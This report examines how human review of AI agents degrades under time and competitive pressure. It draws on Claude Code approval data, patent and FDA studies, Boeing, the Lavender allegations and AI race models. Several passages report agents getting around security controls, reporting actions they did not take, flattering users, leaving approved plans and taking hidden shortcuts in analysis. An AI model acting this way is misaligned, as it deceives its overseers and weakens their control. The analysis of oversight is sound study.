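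Reviewers can cope with too much code without rubber-stamping it by turning down badly prepared changes before spending an hour on them. Some projects have written this into their rules. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found policies on AI contributions in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects, and 74% of those policies required human involvement. However, the survey records only what people say they do. An open-source maintainer can also turn away a stranger more easily than an employee can turn away a colleague whose manager counts merged changes.

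### How often do people approve an agent's requests?

Users may receive dozens of permission requests before an agent opens a pull request. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally required approval by default before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

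According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%, but the two figures may cover different users and periods, so the difference may not be a trend.

A high approval rate is compatible with careful review, because most commands are harmless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, refusing all the dangerous ones lowers a user's approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. Users' responses to plans are more informative. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a task, so they are evidently willing to say no when the question concerns the whole task and they have a view on it, though rejecting a plan may just mean that they wanted something else.

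Anthropic also had an outside company test 1,053 paid participants as they used the agent in a practice environment. Once per session, the company replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 participants (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, the core of a feature called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

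The human testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, or about 5%. If their refusals had been independent of the classifier's, we would expect about 16. Adding the testers as a second check would have reduced the number of missed commands only from 116 to 110.

The testers had none of their own work at risk, so they may have been less careful than users with a real database to lose. Anthropic also published the experiment to support a change to its product. Its data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These data are harder to interpret because users chose their own mode and another AI model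 graded the harm.

Experienced users give up more of these checks in advance. In a separate Anthropic study from February 2026, reported by Blockchain News, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the text of the study as reposted by The Greek Courier, cautions that some users may just have been changing a default setting they never liked.

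Others avoid permission requests. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. As of June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and these rules were often broad enough to cover almost any command.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. A classifier now approves or blocks most actions, and the agent asks the user only in some cases where it has been blocked. According to the published figures, the human check this removes was catching very little, and the change may well make individual sessions safer. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its customers describe engineers receiving finished pull requests from agents that ran overnight. Anthropic also reports that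 business users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, so the remaining human review comes later and has more to cover.

### Which failures do people notice?

All these records show whether somebody approved an agent's work, but very few show whether that decision was right. Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society examined that question more directly by watching scientists review agents' work in a computational biology laboratory. The scientists were testing whether agents could do ordinary research tasks using methods a biologist would accept.

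*The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, describes a task that used videos of fruit flies walking while a small light went on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the flies. It produced a file with numbers inside the permitted range, and the team first took this for a success. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used one fly with a lot of data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the numbers were right, and anyone who checked only the answer would have passed the work. With another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong result.

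Another error involved the labels for whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The program still runs, and the graph still looks plausible. As a quick check for bigger mistakes, the lead researcher plotted the left and right front legs to see whether they alternated, as they do when a fly walks. That check can miss this error because the legs can still alternate when every label is one frame off.

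The researcher could have read the agent's full record, but these records get long. Passi and Singh mention a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about which two presidential birthplaces in the United States are farthest apart. A reviewer can't read that much for every simple question, so she needs to know which few signs to look for. The leg plot worked as a check only because the researcher knew how flies walk. Passi and Singh argue that companies tend to offer users a pause button or an approval prompt because these are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did.

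The fieldwork drew telling cases from benchmark tests that the scientists had set up to find failures. So it can't show how often agents take such shortcuts, or how often a busy laboratory would notice shortcuts it wasn't looking for.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected failures from a much wider group by searching 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, and sorted the complaints into 23 types. They then showed 73 experienced users short scenarios of these failures and asked how serious each one was and how easy it would be to notice. Users generally rated the more serious types as harder to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). Examples included agents that got around security controls or reported actions they hadn't taken.

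These are opinions about scenarios, with only 14 to 17 people rating each type, so they don't measure how often anyone catches such failures. People may also judge a failure more serious because they think they would miss it. But the study does give a good reason not to judge oversight by users' complaints. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure, and the types they recalled had almost no relation to the types they later said they had experienced. Excessive flattery had happened to 13 of the 16 people asked about it, yet none had mentioned it. If people forget failures they noticed, a company that asks its reviewers how the agents have been doing will get a poor count even of those.

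The Reddit complaints also show a limit to approving plans instead of individual commands. In Mittal and colleagues' sample, 11.5% of the reported failures involved an agent departing from the expected course of a task, sometimes after the user had approved its plan. Even a user who thinks hard about plans and rejects 39% of them can end up with an agent that doesn't follow the plan they approved.

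Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than those who had only imagined it, and they were more willing to delegate again. They may have become complacent or learned how to deal with failures. One participant, whose agent had changed more than they wanted, discarded the work and redid the fix by hand. They rated the failure as only slightly serious but now read the changed lines before accepting them, "rather than trusting the agent's summary of what it changed".

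## What happens to approvals when human institutions give reviewers less time?

Records of agent-written code rarely show whether an approval was right. Patent offices and drug regulators have decades of records, and researchers can check many of their decisions against later events or a second authority's decision. In a few cases, they can also see what changed when the same reviewers had less time.

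### Patent examiners who lose time with each promotion

A US patent examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application. In that time she reads it, searches earlier patents and publications, writes up her objections and answers the applicant's arguments. The law presumes that the application deserves a patent, so she has to grant it unless she can give a reason to refuse it, even if she has run out of time to find one.

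The hours an examiner gets for an application depend on the technical field and the examiner's pay grade. For an application in artificial intelligence, a GS-7 examiner gets 45.1 hours and a GS-14 examiner gets 23.4. Each promotion in between cuts the allowance by roughly 10 to 15%.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these cuts as a natural experiment. They followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. To address the possibility that the office promotes lenient people, they compared each examiner's decisions with her own at other grades. Supervisors also assign applications more or less at random within a technical group, so senior examiners shouldn't be getting better inventions. To check this, Frakes and Wasserman confirmed that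 the share of applications previously filed in Europe and Japan did not change meaningfully as examiners were promoted.

Patent examiners' grant rates rose with every promotion. An examiner's grant rate at GS-14 was 18.6 percentage points higher than it had been at GS-7, or 10.3 points higher after controlling for years of experience. The average grant rate across all applications was 68%.

Grant rates eventually fell when examiners stayed in the same grade. At GS-14, the rate jumped on promotion, then fell by more than five percentage points by the ninth year. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to build a case for refusal in the time they have, until another promotion cuts that time again.

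Examiners with less time also checked differently. An examiner can reject an invention as not new by finding one earlier document that covers it. Rejecting it as obvious takes longer, because she has to piece together several documents and explain why a competent person would have combined them. Between GS-7 and GS-14, obviousness rejections fell by about five percentage points, from roughly 45% of all rejections, while the other kinds levelled out. Finding the missing access check at the invoice company would take this slower kind of work, because the error is visible only when someone compares the changed lines with the old code.

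To assess the quality of the additional patents, Frakes and Wasserman looked at 172,103 US patents whose applicants had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. On average, 44% succeeded at both offices. Patents granted by an examiner at GS-14 were 7 percentage points less likely to do so than those the same examiner had granted at GS-7. Either the additional patents were worse than the rest or examiners had started to accept weaker versions of applications they would have granted anyway. Foreign offices also make mistakes, so this is evidence of lower quality but doesn't show how many patents were invalid.

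The main rival explanation is lighter supervision, because the last two promotions let examiners sign off on their own work. But 14.8 of the 18.6 points came before those promotions. Supervisors could have relaxed informally before then, and Frakes and Wasserman reply that examiners who were slacking would have had no reason to drop obviousness rejections in particular. That reply seems weak, since someone avoiding work might well start with the most laborious part. The decline within each grade is more convincing evidence against lighter supervision, because supervisors would have to relax suddenly at each promotion and then slowly become stricter again to produce it.

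Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every patent examiner as much time as a GS-7 examiner would lower the office's grant rate by about 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 patents a year. The estimate doesn't separate the effect of time from that of experience, so the true figure could be considerably lower. But the same examiners approved more applications when they had less time, and the patents they approved did worse elsewhere, so the direction of the effect is still among the best-supported findings on review under time pressure.

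### Do drug deadlines lead to unsafe approvals?

In 1992, US drug companies began paying fees that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could use to hire reviewers. In return, the agency promised to decide on 90% of new drugs by a target date. For standard drugs, the target was initially twelve months after an application and later ten. For priority drugs, it was six. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law requires the agency to meet any particular deadline, but missing too many could cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees.

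Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs approved shortly before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times. They reported that 14% of the first group and 3% of the second later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US label.

The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. Its deputy director for drugs, Douglas Throckmorton, also said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, there would be few drugs approved at other times to compare them with.

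Carpenter replied that July with corrected figures. He admitted leaving out "four or five" black-box warnings but said many were also missing from the FDA's records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that he now found severe problems in 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and in 5% of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs against 11, so moving a few from one group to the other would noticeably change the result. The 88 drugs are also only 28% of the total, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority", so the two sides were probably counting different things.

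In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with a longer record. They began by showing that the deadlines affected when the FDA approved drugs. Among priority drugs still under review, the approval rate in the sixth month was eight times the rate in the fourth and almost twelve times the rate in the eighth. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed. For standard drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth after Congress and the FDA shortened the target, which would be difficult to explain if the deadline had no effect.

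The evidence on safety is much less precise. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The published standard errors imply 95% intervals of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. The results are therefore consistent with anything from a slight increase in risk to a very large one.

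Drugs approved just before a deadline may also differ from the others for reasons unrelated to haste. A drug with confusing trial results will probably take up more of the available time than a simple one, and may be more dangerous however long the review lasts. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease treated, the company's experience, the drug's novelty and its priority status, and compared matched groups of similar drugs, but they acknowledge that this can't rule out every difference. Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli dispute that the link exists. In a comment titled *Time Enough for Safety*, they say the 2012 paper contains data errors and omits obvious confounding variables. After making their own corrections, they found a relationship that was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

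Nobody has clearly settled the matter since. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and just before major national holidays. Drugs approved at these times had significantly more adverse effects, including deaths. That supports the idea that rushed reviews are worse, but Cohen and colleagues concluded that the official deadlines weren't driving the increase. According to *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, in Becker's Hospital Review, an FDA spokesperson responded that almost 40% of approvals came in December from the 1980s to 1992, and that approvals have been more spread out since. Official deadlines may therefore have replaced the December rush with several smaller ones.

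If deadlines did make approvals less safe, part of the reason may be rushed work at the end of a review. In 2003, FDA staff told government inspectors that they rushed to finish drug labels, which doctors use to check a drug's risks and who should not take it. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the agency consulted outside advisory committees less often after the deadlines began. A later black-box warning could therefore mean that the agency was right to approve the drug but did so with an incomplete label. A study that counted only wrongful approvals would miss such failures.

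### What Boeing's reviewers told the regulator

The FDA and the patent office use their own staff to examine applications, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. These employees, called authorized representatives, are supposed to act for the regulator while they work for the company.

The Boeing 737 MAX went through this system. Two of the planes crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The majority staff of the US House transportation committee reconstructed the approval in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

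In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he judged the result catastrophic. The safety case assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. According to the committee, several authorized representatives knew about the test but did not tell the FAA. The people best placed to warn the FAA were Boeing employees, and 39% of the representatives who answered a 2016 internal survey said they had felt undue pressure.

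A different group at the FAA decided what pilots had to learn. Boeing had first described MCAS to these officials as a system that would operate only in unusual high-speed conditions. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail much further. In 2016, Boeing asked the officials to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed without knowing about the change. The Boeing pilot who made the request later faced fraud charges, and a jury acquitted him. Many airline pilots first heard of the system after the first crash.

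Competition made these omissions valuable to Boeing. Airbus had already launched a more fuel-efficient rival, the A320neo, and Boeing was selling the MAX partly on the promise that pilots of older 737s would need little retraining. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed simulator training. According to internal minutes from 2013, presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training.

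This looks like an information problem more than a shortage of review time. The officials who approved the manual could have spent another week on it without discovering the new version of MCAS, unless they had asked Boeing's engineers or tested the system themselves. The people who controlled the report had something to gain from leaving things out, as in Tirole's model of a supervisor who hides bad news. Aghion and Tirole's model of an overloaded boss fits less well, because that boss knows she hasn't checked.

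The committee had access to emails, test records and witnesses, so its report is strong evidence of how the warning got lost in this case. It can't show how often delegated checking fails, since congressional staff investigated the MAX because it had crashed. The FAA also relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while commercial flying became much safer. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the MAX had complied with the certification rules, which the committee took as a sign that the rules were inadequate.

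### Twenty-second approvals in military targeting

The best-known claim about people rubber-stamping an AI system's output comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published *"Lavender"* in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war.

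One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and contributed nothing except a stamp of approval. According to Abraham's sources, officers usually just confirmed that the person was male, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. The sources said the army allowed officers to rely on the list after it checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system right about 90% of the time.

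If those accounts are accurate, the check would have missed many of the errors it was meant to catch. The sources described suspects who had given their phones to a son, an older brother or another man, all of whom would pass a check that the target was male. The army could use the sample to estimate roughly how often the list was wrong, but an officer couldn't use it to determine whether the name in front of him was a mistake.

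The Israeli military rejected this description. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently examine whether each target is lawful. That requirement could exist even if an officer spent only 20 seconds on a target. Because the records are secret, nobody outside the military can compare the rule with what officers did.

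The 20-second figure is one person's account of his own practice, though the article presents it as typical. The Guardian published the same testimony at the same time, but Abraham had shared it with the paper, so its story isn't independent confirmation. The testimony is a serious allegation from people who say they took part, but we can't use it to estimate how many strikes followed such a check or how many a longer review would have prevented.

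Even so, the number of names matters. At 20 seconds each, one person could go through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour each, it would take 37,000 hours, or around 18 years of full-time work. An army that wanted to use the whole list within weeks would have had to either find hundreds of analysts to review it properly or accept a shorter list.

### Layered checks on an aircraft carrier

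Investigators study Boeing and Lavender because people died, so those cases alone can't show whether time pressure usually makes layered checks fail. Answering that also requires looking at places where the checks seem to work.

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Planes may land about a minute apart on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel, weapons and young sailors, many of them new to the job. Before each plane lands, the crew sets the arresting gear, the cables that stop it, for its type and weight. Several people confirm the settings aloud over different channels, while others watch the approach and can order the pilot to go around again.

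Anyone on deck, including the most junior sailor, can stop operations without asking a superior. They aren't punished for stopping a landing unnecessarily, and may be praised publicly if they turn out to be right. By contrast, the engineer at the invoice company is worse off when she holds up a good change, and the benefit of catching a bad one may never be visible.

The checkers also see what they are checking directly. A sailor can spot a tool on the runway without relying on a colleague's summary. If the settings are wrong, everyone finds out within a minute, so the crew gets constant feedback on whether its checks work. Refusing a landing does little harm, since the plane can usually circle and try again.

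Rochlin and colleagues chose carriers for their good safety record, so their study has the opposite selection problem from an accident report. They had no comparison group of carriers with fewer checks, and serious accidents do happen on flight decks. Their fieldwork is better at showing that fast, layered checking is possible than at showing which part of the arrangement makes it work.

### Which features carry over to AI agents?

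The patent office's default applies most directly to AI review. An engineer who can't say what is wrong with a change will usually approve it, even though no law requires her to. When she has less time to find reasons, she will approve more changes, and she will probably first drop the checks that need several pieces of evidence. Boeing's arrangement also closely resembles that of companies that use one AI agent to report on another's work, if the training or instructions of both agents reward finished changes.

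The size of the patent effect doesn't apply to Claude Code. Patent examiners refused about a third of applications, so the grant rate had plenty of room to rise. Claude Code users already approve more than 90% of permission requests, so rushing them couldn't raise their approval rate by ten points. The damage from rushing would have to appear in which requests they refused.

A promotion schedule reduced patent examiners' time regardless of the quality of the applications. People who review agents may instead cut their own time because the agents seem to be doing well, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did when they had better AI. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) reports that operators of useful agents also lose track of what the agents have done and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. The paper draws on existing research and 14 expert interviews, and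 does not measure either change.

The examiners' slow recovery may be harder to repeat when reviewing AI agents. The examiners became stricter over years in the same grade, with the same time allowance and a fairly stable kind of application. A reviewer whose agents change every few months may not work with any of them long enough to learn where it goes wrong.

AI reviewers have no holidays or careers at the company, so some of the human causes of hurried approval don't apply to them. They still work within limits on time and compute, and a company under pressure can tighten those limits as easily as the patent office cuts an examiner's hours. Unlike the patent office, the company can also have the same model review the same change again with more time and compute and no memory of its first verdict. If second reviews keep finding defects that the first ones missed, the company knows that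 the original limits are too tight.

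## Does competition remove review from AI development?

A patent examiner loses hours because of a rule. The engineer at the invoice company could be allowed a full hour for every change and still come under pressure to spend less, because the agents get faster while she reads at the same speed.

### The speed penalty when agents get faster

Suppose an agent spends 10 hours on a change, an engineer spends an hour reviewing it, and the agent waits for the review before starting the next change. Each change takes 11 hours, so dropping the review would raise output by 10%. If the agent needs only one hour, dropping the review doubles output, and if it needs six minutes, doing so multiplies output by 11. In general, when the work takes w hours and the review takes v, dropping the review multiplies output by 1 + v/w. The gain therefore grows as the agent gets faster, even if the review still takes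 an hour.

Review also removes most of the gain from a faster agent. Replacing the 10-hour agent with the six-minute one would raise output a hundredfold without review, but with the engineer reviewing each change, output rises only tenfold, from one change every 11 hours to one every 66 minutes. However fast the agent becomes, the company can't ship more than one reviewed change an hour.

Few companies would leave an agent idle during review, though. It can start on the next change while several engineers review earlier ones. Ten engineers could keep up with an agent that finishes a change every six minutes, so the company would ship as much as it would without review. Each change would reach customers an hour later, but the main drawback would be paying ten engineers. If an engineer costs $100 an hour and the agent costs $5 a change, an hour's review makes up about 95% of the cost of each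 change. When a programmer on the same wage spent 10 hours writing the change, review made up about 9%.

Extra reviewers can't remove the delay when each change builds on the one before. If an agent has to make ten six-minute changes in order and wait an hour for approval after each, the job takes 11 hours instead of one, however many engineers are available. A tool that let the engineer review each change equally well in 36 seconds would bring the delay back down to 10% of the time spent making the changes, but it is hard to know whether the faster review is equally good.

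McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running an AI agent on a customer-service task in banking. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, make up another 20 to 25%. Variable costs exclude computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, so oversight is a smaller share of the total cost. The consultancy bases the figure on its own experience and notes that tasks such as writing code use many more tokens. The oversight figure has been widely repeated, including in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB.

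If the estimate is right, a bank that dropped oversight could run the same agent for 25 to 30% of the variable cost. Oversight can be this expensive even if people check only some of the work. McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of runs for a different task, opening accounts for new customers. If the customer-service figure assumed a similar share, and all the oversight money went on such reviews, reviewing every run would multiply variable costs by roughly four to eight.

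But review doesn't necessarily make agents unprofitable. McKinsey also gives an illustrative example in which five to seven agents open a bank account, supervised by two to four teams of people. The total cost per customer still falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30. A bank could therefore keep its reviewers and still save a lot of money, as long as it didn't have to match the prices of a rival that had dismissed them.

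### When would each company drop review whatever its rival does?

Suppose the invoice company has one rival selling much the same software. The table gives invented annual profits for the invoice company, in millions of dollars. The rival faces the same choices and payoffs.

| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice company keeps review | 10 | 4 |
| Invoice company drops review | 14 | 8 |

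A company that drops review alone ships features sooner and wins customers from the other. If both drop it, neither gains an advantage, and the extra errors make customers wary of both. But the invoice company and its rival each earn 4 more by dropping review, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop it and earn 8 each, although they could have earned 10 each by keeping it. This can happen even when both managers are careful and understand the risk.

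Liability can reverse this result. If a company that drops review expects to pay $5 million a year in damages, dropping it earns $9 million when the rival keeps review and $3 million when the rival doesn't, so keeping review is better in both cases. But liability only has this effect if the expected damages exceed what the company gains by dropping review. Suppose that dropping review creates a 20% yearly chance of a leak that would cost $50 million in damages, but that victims trace only one leak in four back to the company. The company then expects to pay $2.5 million a year, which is less than the $4 million it gains. Silent defects are the hardest to deter through liability because many of them never lead to a claim.

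Customers can also punish a company for skipping review. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models customers who refuse the products of developers found to have ignored safety precautions, so those developers earn nothing. Suppose the same happens to the invoice company with probability p if it drops review, and the other payoffs stay the same. If the rival keeps review, dropping it earns 14(1 − p) on average, which is less than the 10 from keeping it when p is above about 29%. If the rival has dropped review, dropping it too earns 8(1 − p) on average, which is less than the 4 from keeping it when p is above 50%. Between those two values of p, each company does best by copying the other, so both could keep review for years, or both could drop it because each expected the other to.

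Even without lawsuits or boycotts, companies have a reason to prevent errors that hurt their own business. If dropping review led to outages that cost the invoice company more than 4 a year in repairs and lost sales, the company would keep review for its own benefit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that competition doesn't always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Self-interest probably protects customers better against crashes than against silent defects like the invoice leak.

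The table also leaves out a third option, which may be more tempting than the other two. The company can keep the approval step but cut the time spent on each change from an hour to a minute. It then gets nearly all the extra speed and can still truthfully tell customers that an engineer approves every change. Customers who ask for human approval may therefore not get the examination they wanted. Liability and customer pressure can protect the examination itself only if someone outside the company can tell a careful approval from a quick one.

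### What do people do in an experimental race?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a game with a similar conflict. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Players who won or tied risked a setback, and the risk was greater the more often they had chosen Unsafe. For someone who always chose Unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

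*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which uses the same game, points out that Unsafe gives a higher payoff in each round whatever the rival does, and that its only disadvantage is the risk that accumulates over later rounds. Review involves a similar tradeoff, because its burden is visible immediately, while the errors it prevents would mostly appear later, if at all.

Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses failed. People chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the best predictor was the rival's last move. In the fullest model, when the two players were level, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than those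 who were ahead, though this result was less stable and lost statistical significance in one version of the analysis.

The experiment supports the idea that people copy a rival who cuts corners. It can't show that competition made them less careful to begin with, because no one worked alone for comparison. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. If it had hurt customers, players might have taken more risks, or felt guilty and taken fewer.

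### Does it help to know how far ahead a rival is?

Companies often know little about each other's progress, which could make them safer, according to one of the best-known models of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its system succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

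A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its system succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The other main parameter, μ, measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 0.5, the least capable team can beat the most capable one by dropping all precautions while the other takes them all. If μ is 10, dropping all precautions makes up for only a tenth of the range in capability.

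Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams choose the same s, and one of them considers reducing it by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

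s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise, safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises.

When each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses safety s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, which is full safety. Weaker teams therefore take fewer precautions to improve their chance of winning. When every team knows every capability, the strongest always wins. It chooses s = Δ/e, again capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake. A leader with a rival close behind therefore takes very few precautions.

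For two teams with an enmity of 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Importance of skill (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that, in their model, disaster is always least likely when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If teams know their own capability, also knowing their rivals' can raise or lower the risk, depending on the situation. With enmity and μ both at 0.5, the probability of disaster for two teams is 78% if each knows only its own capability and 67% if each also knows the other's. The number of teams can matter more than what they know. With enmity at 1, μ at 2 and no information about capability, the probability of disaster is zero for two teams and 60% for five.

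The model has one race with one winner, and each team chooses its precautions once. But software companies release products repeatedly and can respond when a rival changes course. Fudenberg and Koh (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026) analyse two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk generally grows as the gap widens.

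When the disaster risk is low, the two firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and they can sustain a policy of pacing, in which a firm that gets too far ahead of safety research pauses until the research or its rival catches up. In between, either behaviour can be stable. In a simplified case, suppose the disaster risk is constant whenever the firms are ahead of safety research, profits grow by 10% a year if both race, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. Keeping pace with safety research would halve their profit growth to 5% a year, so both would be better off pacing if racing carried a yearly disaster risk above about 5%. Even then, each firm would also have to expect the other to hold back.

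In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy has the opposite effect. Pacing becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that breaks the arrangement can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The two models' results differ because they allow different responses. In the first model, a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by cutting its precautions. In the second, a firm can keep pausing as long as it sees the other doing so, and the threat of a renewed race discourages both from breaking away.

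AI companies can change their plans from month to month, so the second model seems closer to their situation. But it gives only limited reason to expect review to survive competition. Rivals can test what a released AI system can do, but they can't see how long an engineer spent reading the code behind it, so a company that quietly stopped reading could benefit for a long time before anyone responded. Also, the firms in the model hold back only because a disaster would end their own profits, a much stronger motive than the invoice company had to protect its customers.

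### What did Anthropic change in its safety policy?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company deals with catastrophic risks from its models. Earlier versions included what Anthropic called a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, so development would have to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

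The reasoning in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is close to that of the two-company game. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but describes it as likely enough to prepare for, so the prospect of competition was sufficient to change the policy.

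In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed not only competition but also the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards on its own. A RAND report had described its own highest security standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

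Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. The old pledge was also weaker than many people believed, because a footnote already allowed the company to lower its requirements if a competitor was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also repeat an argument for the change, that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt.

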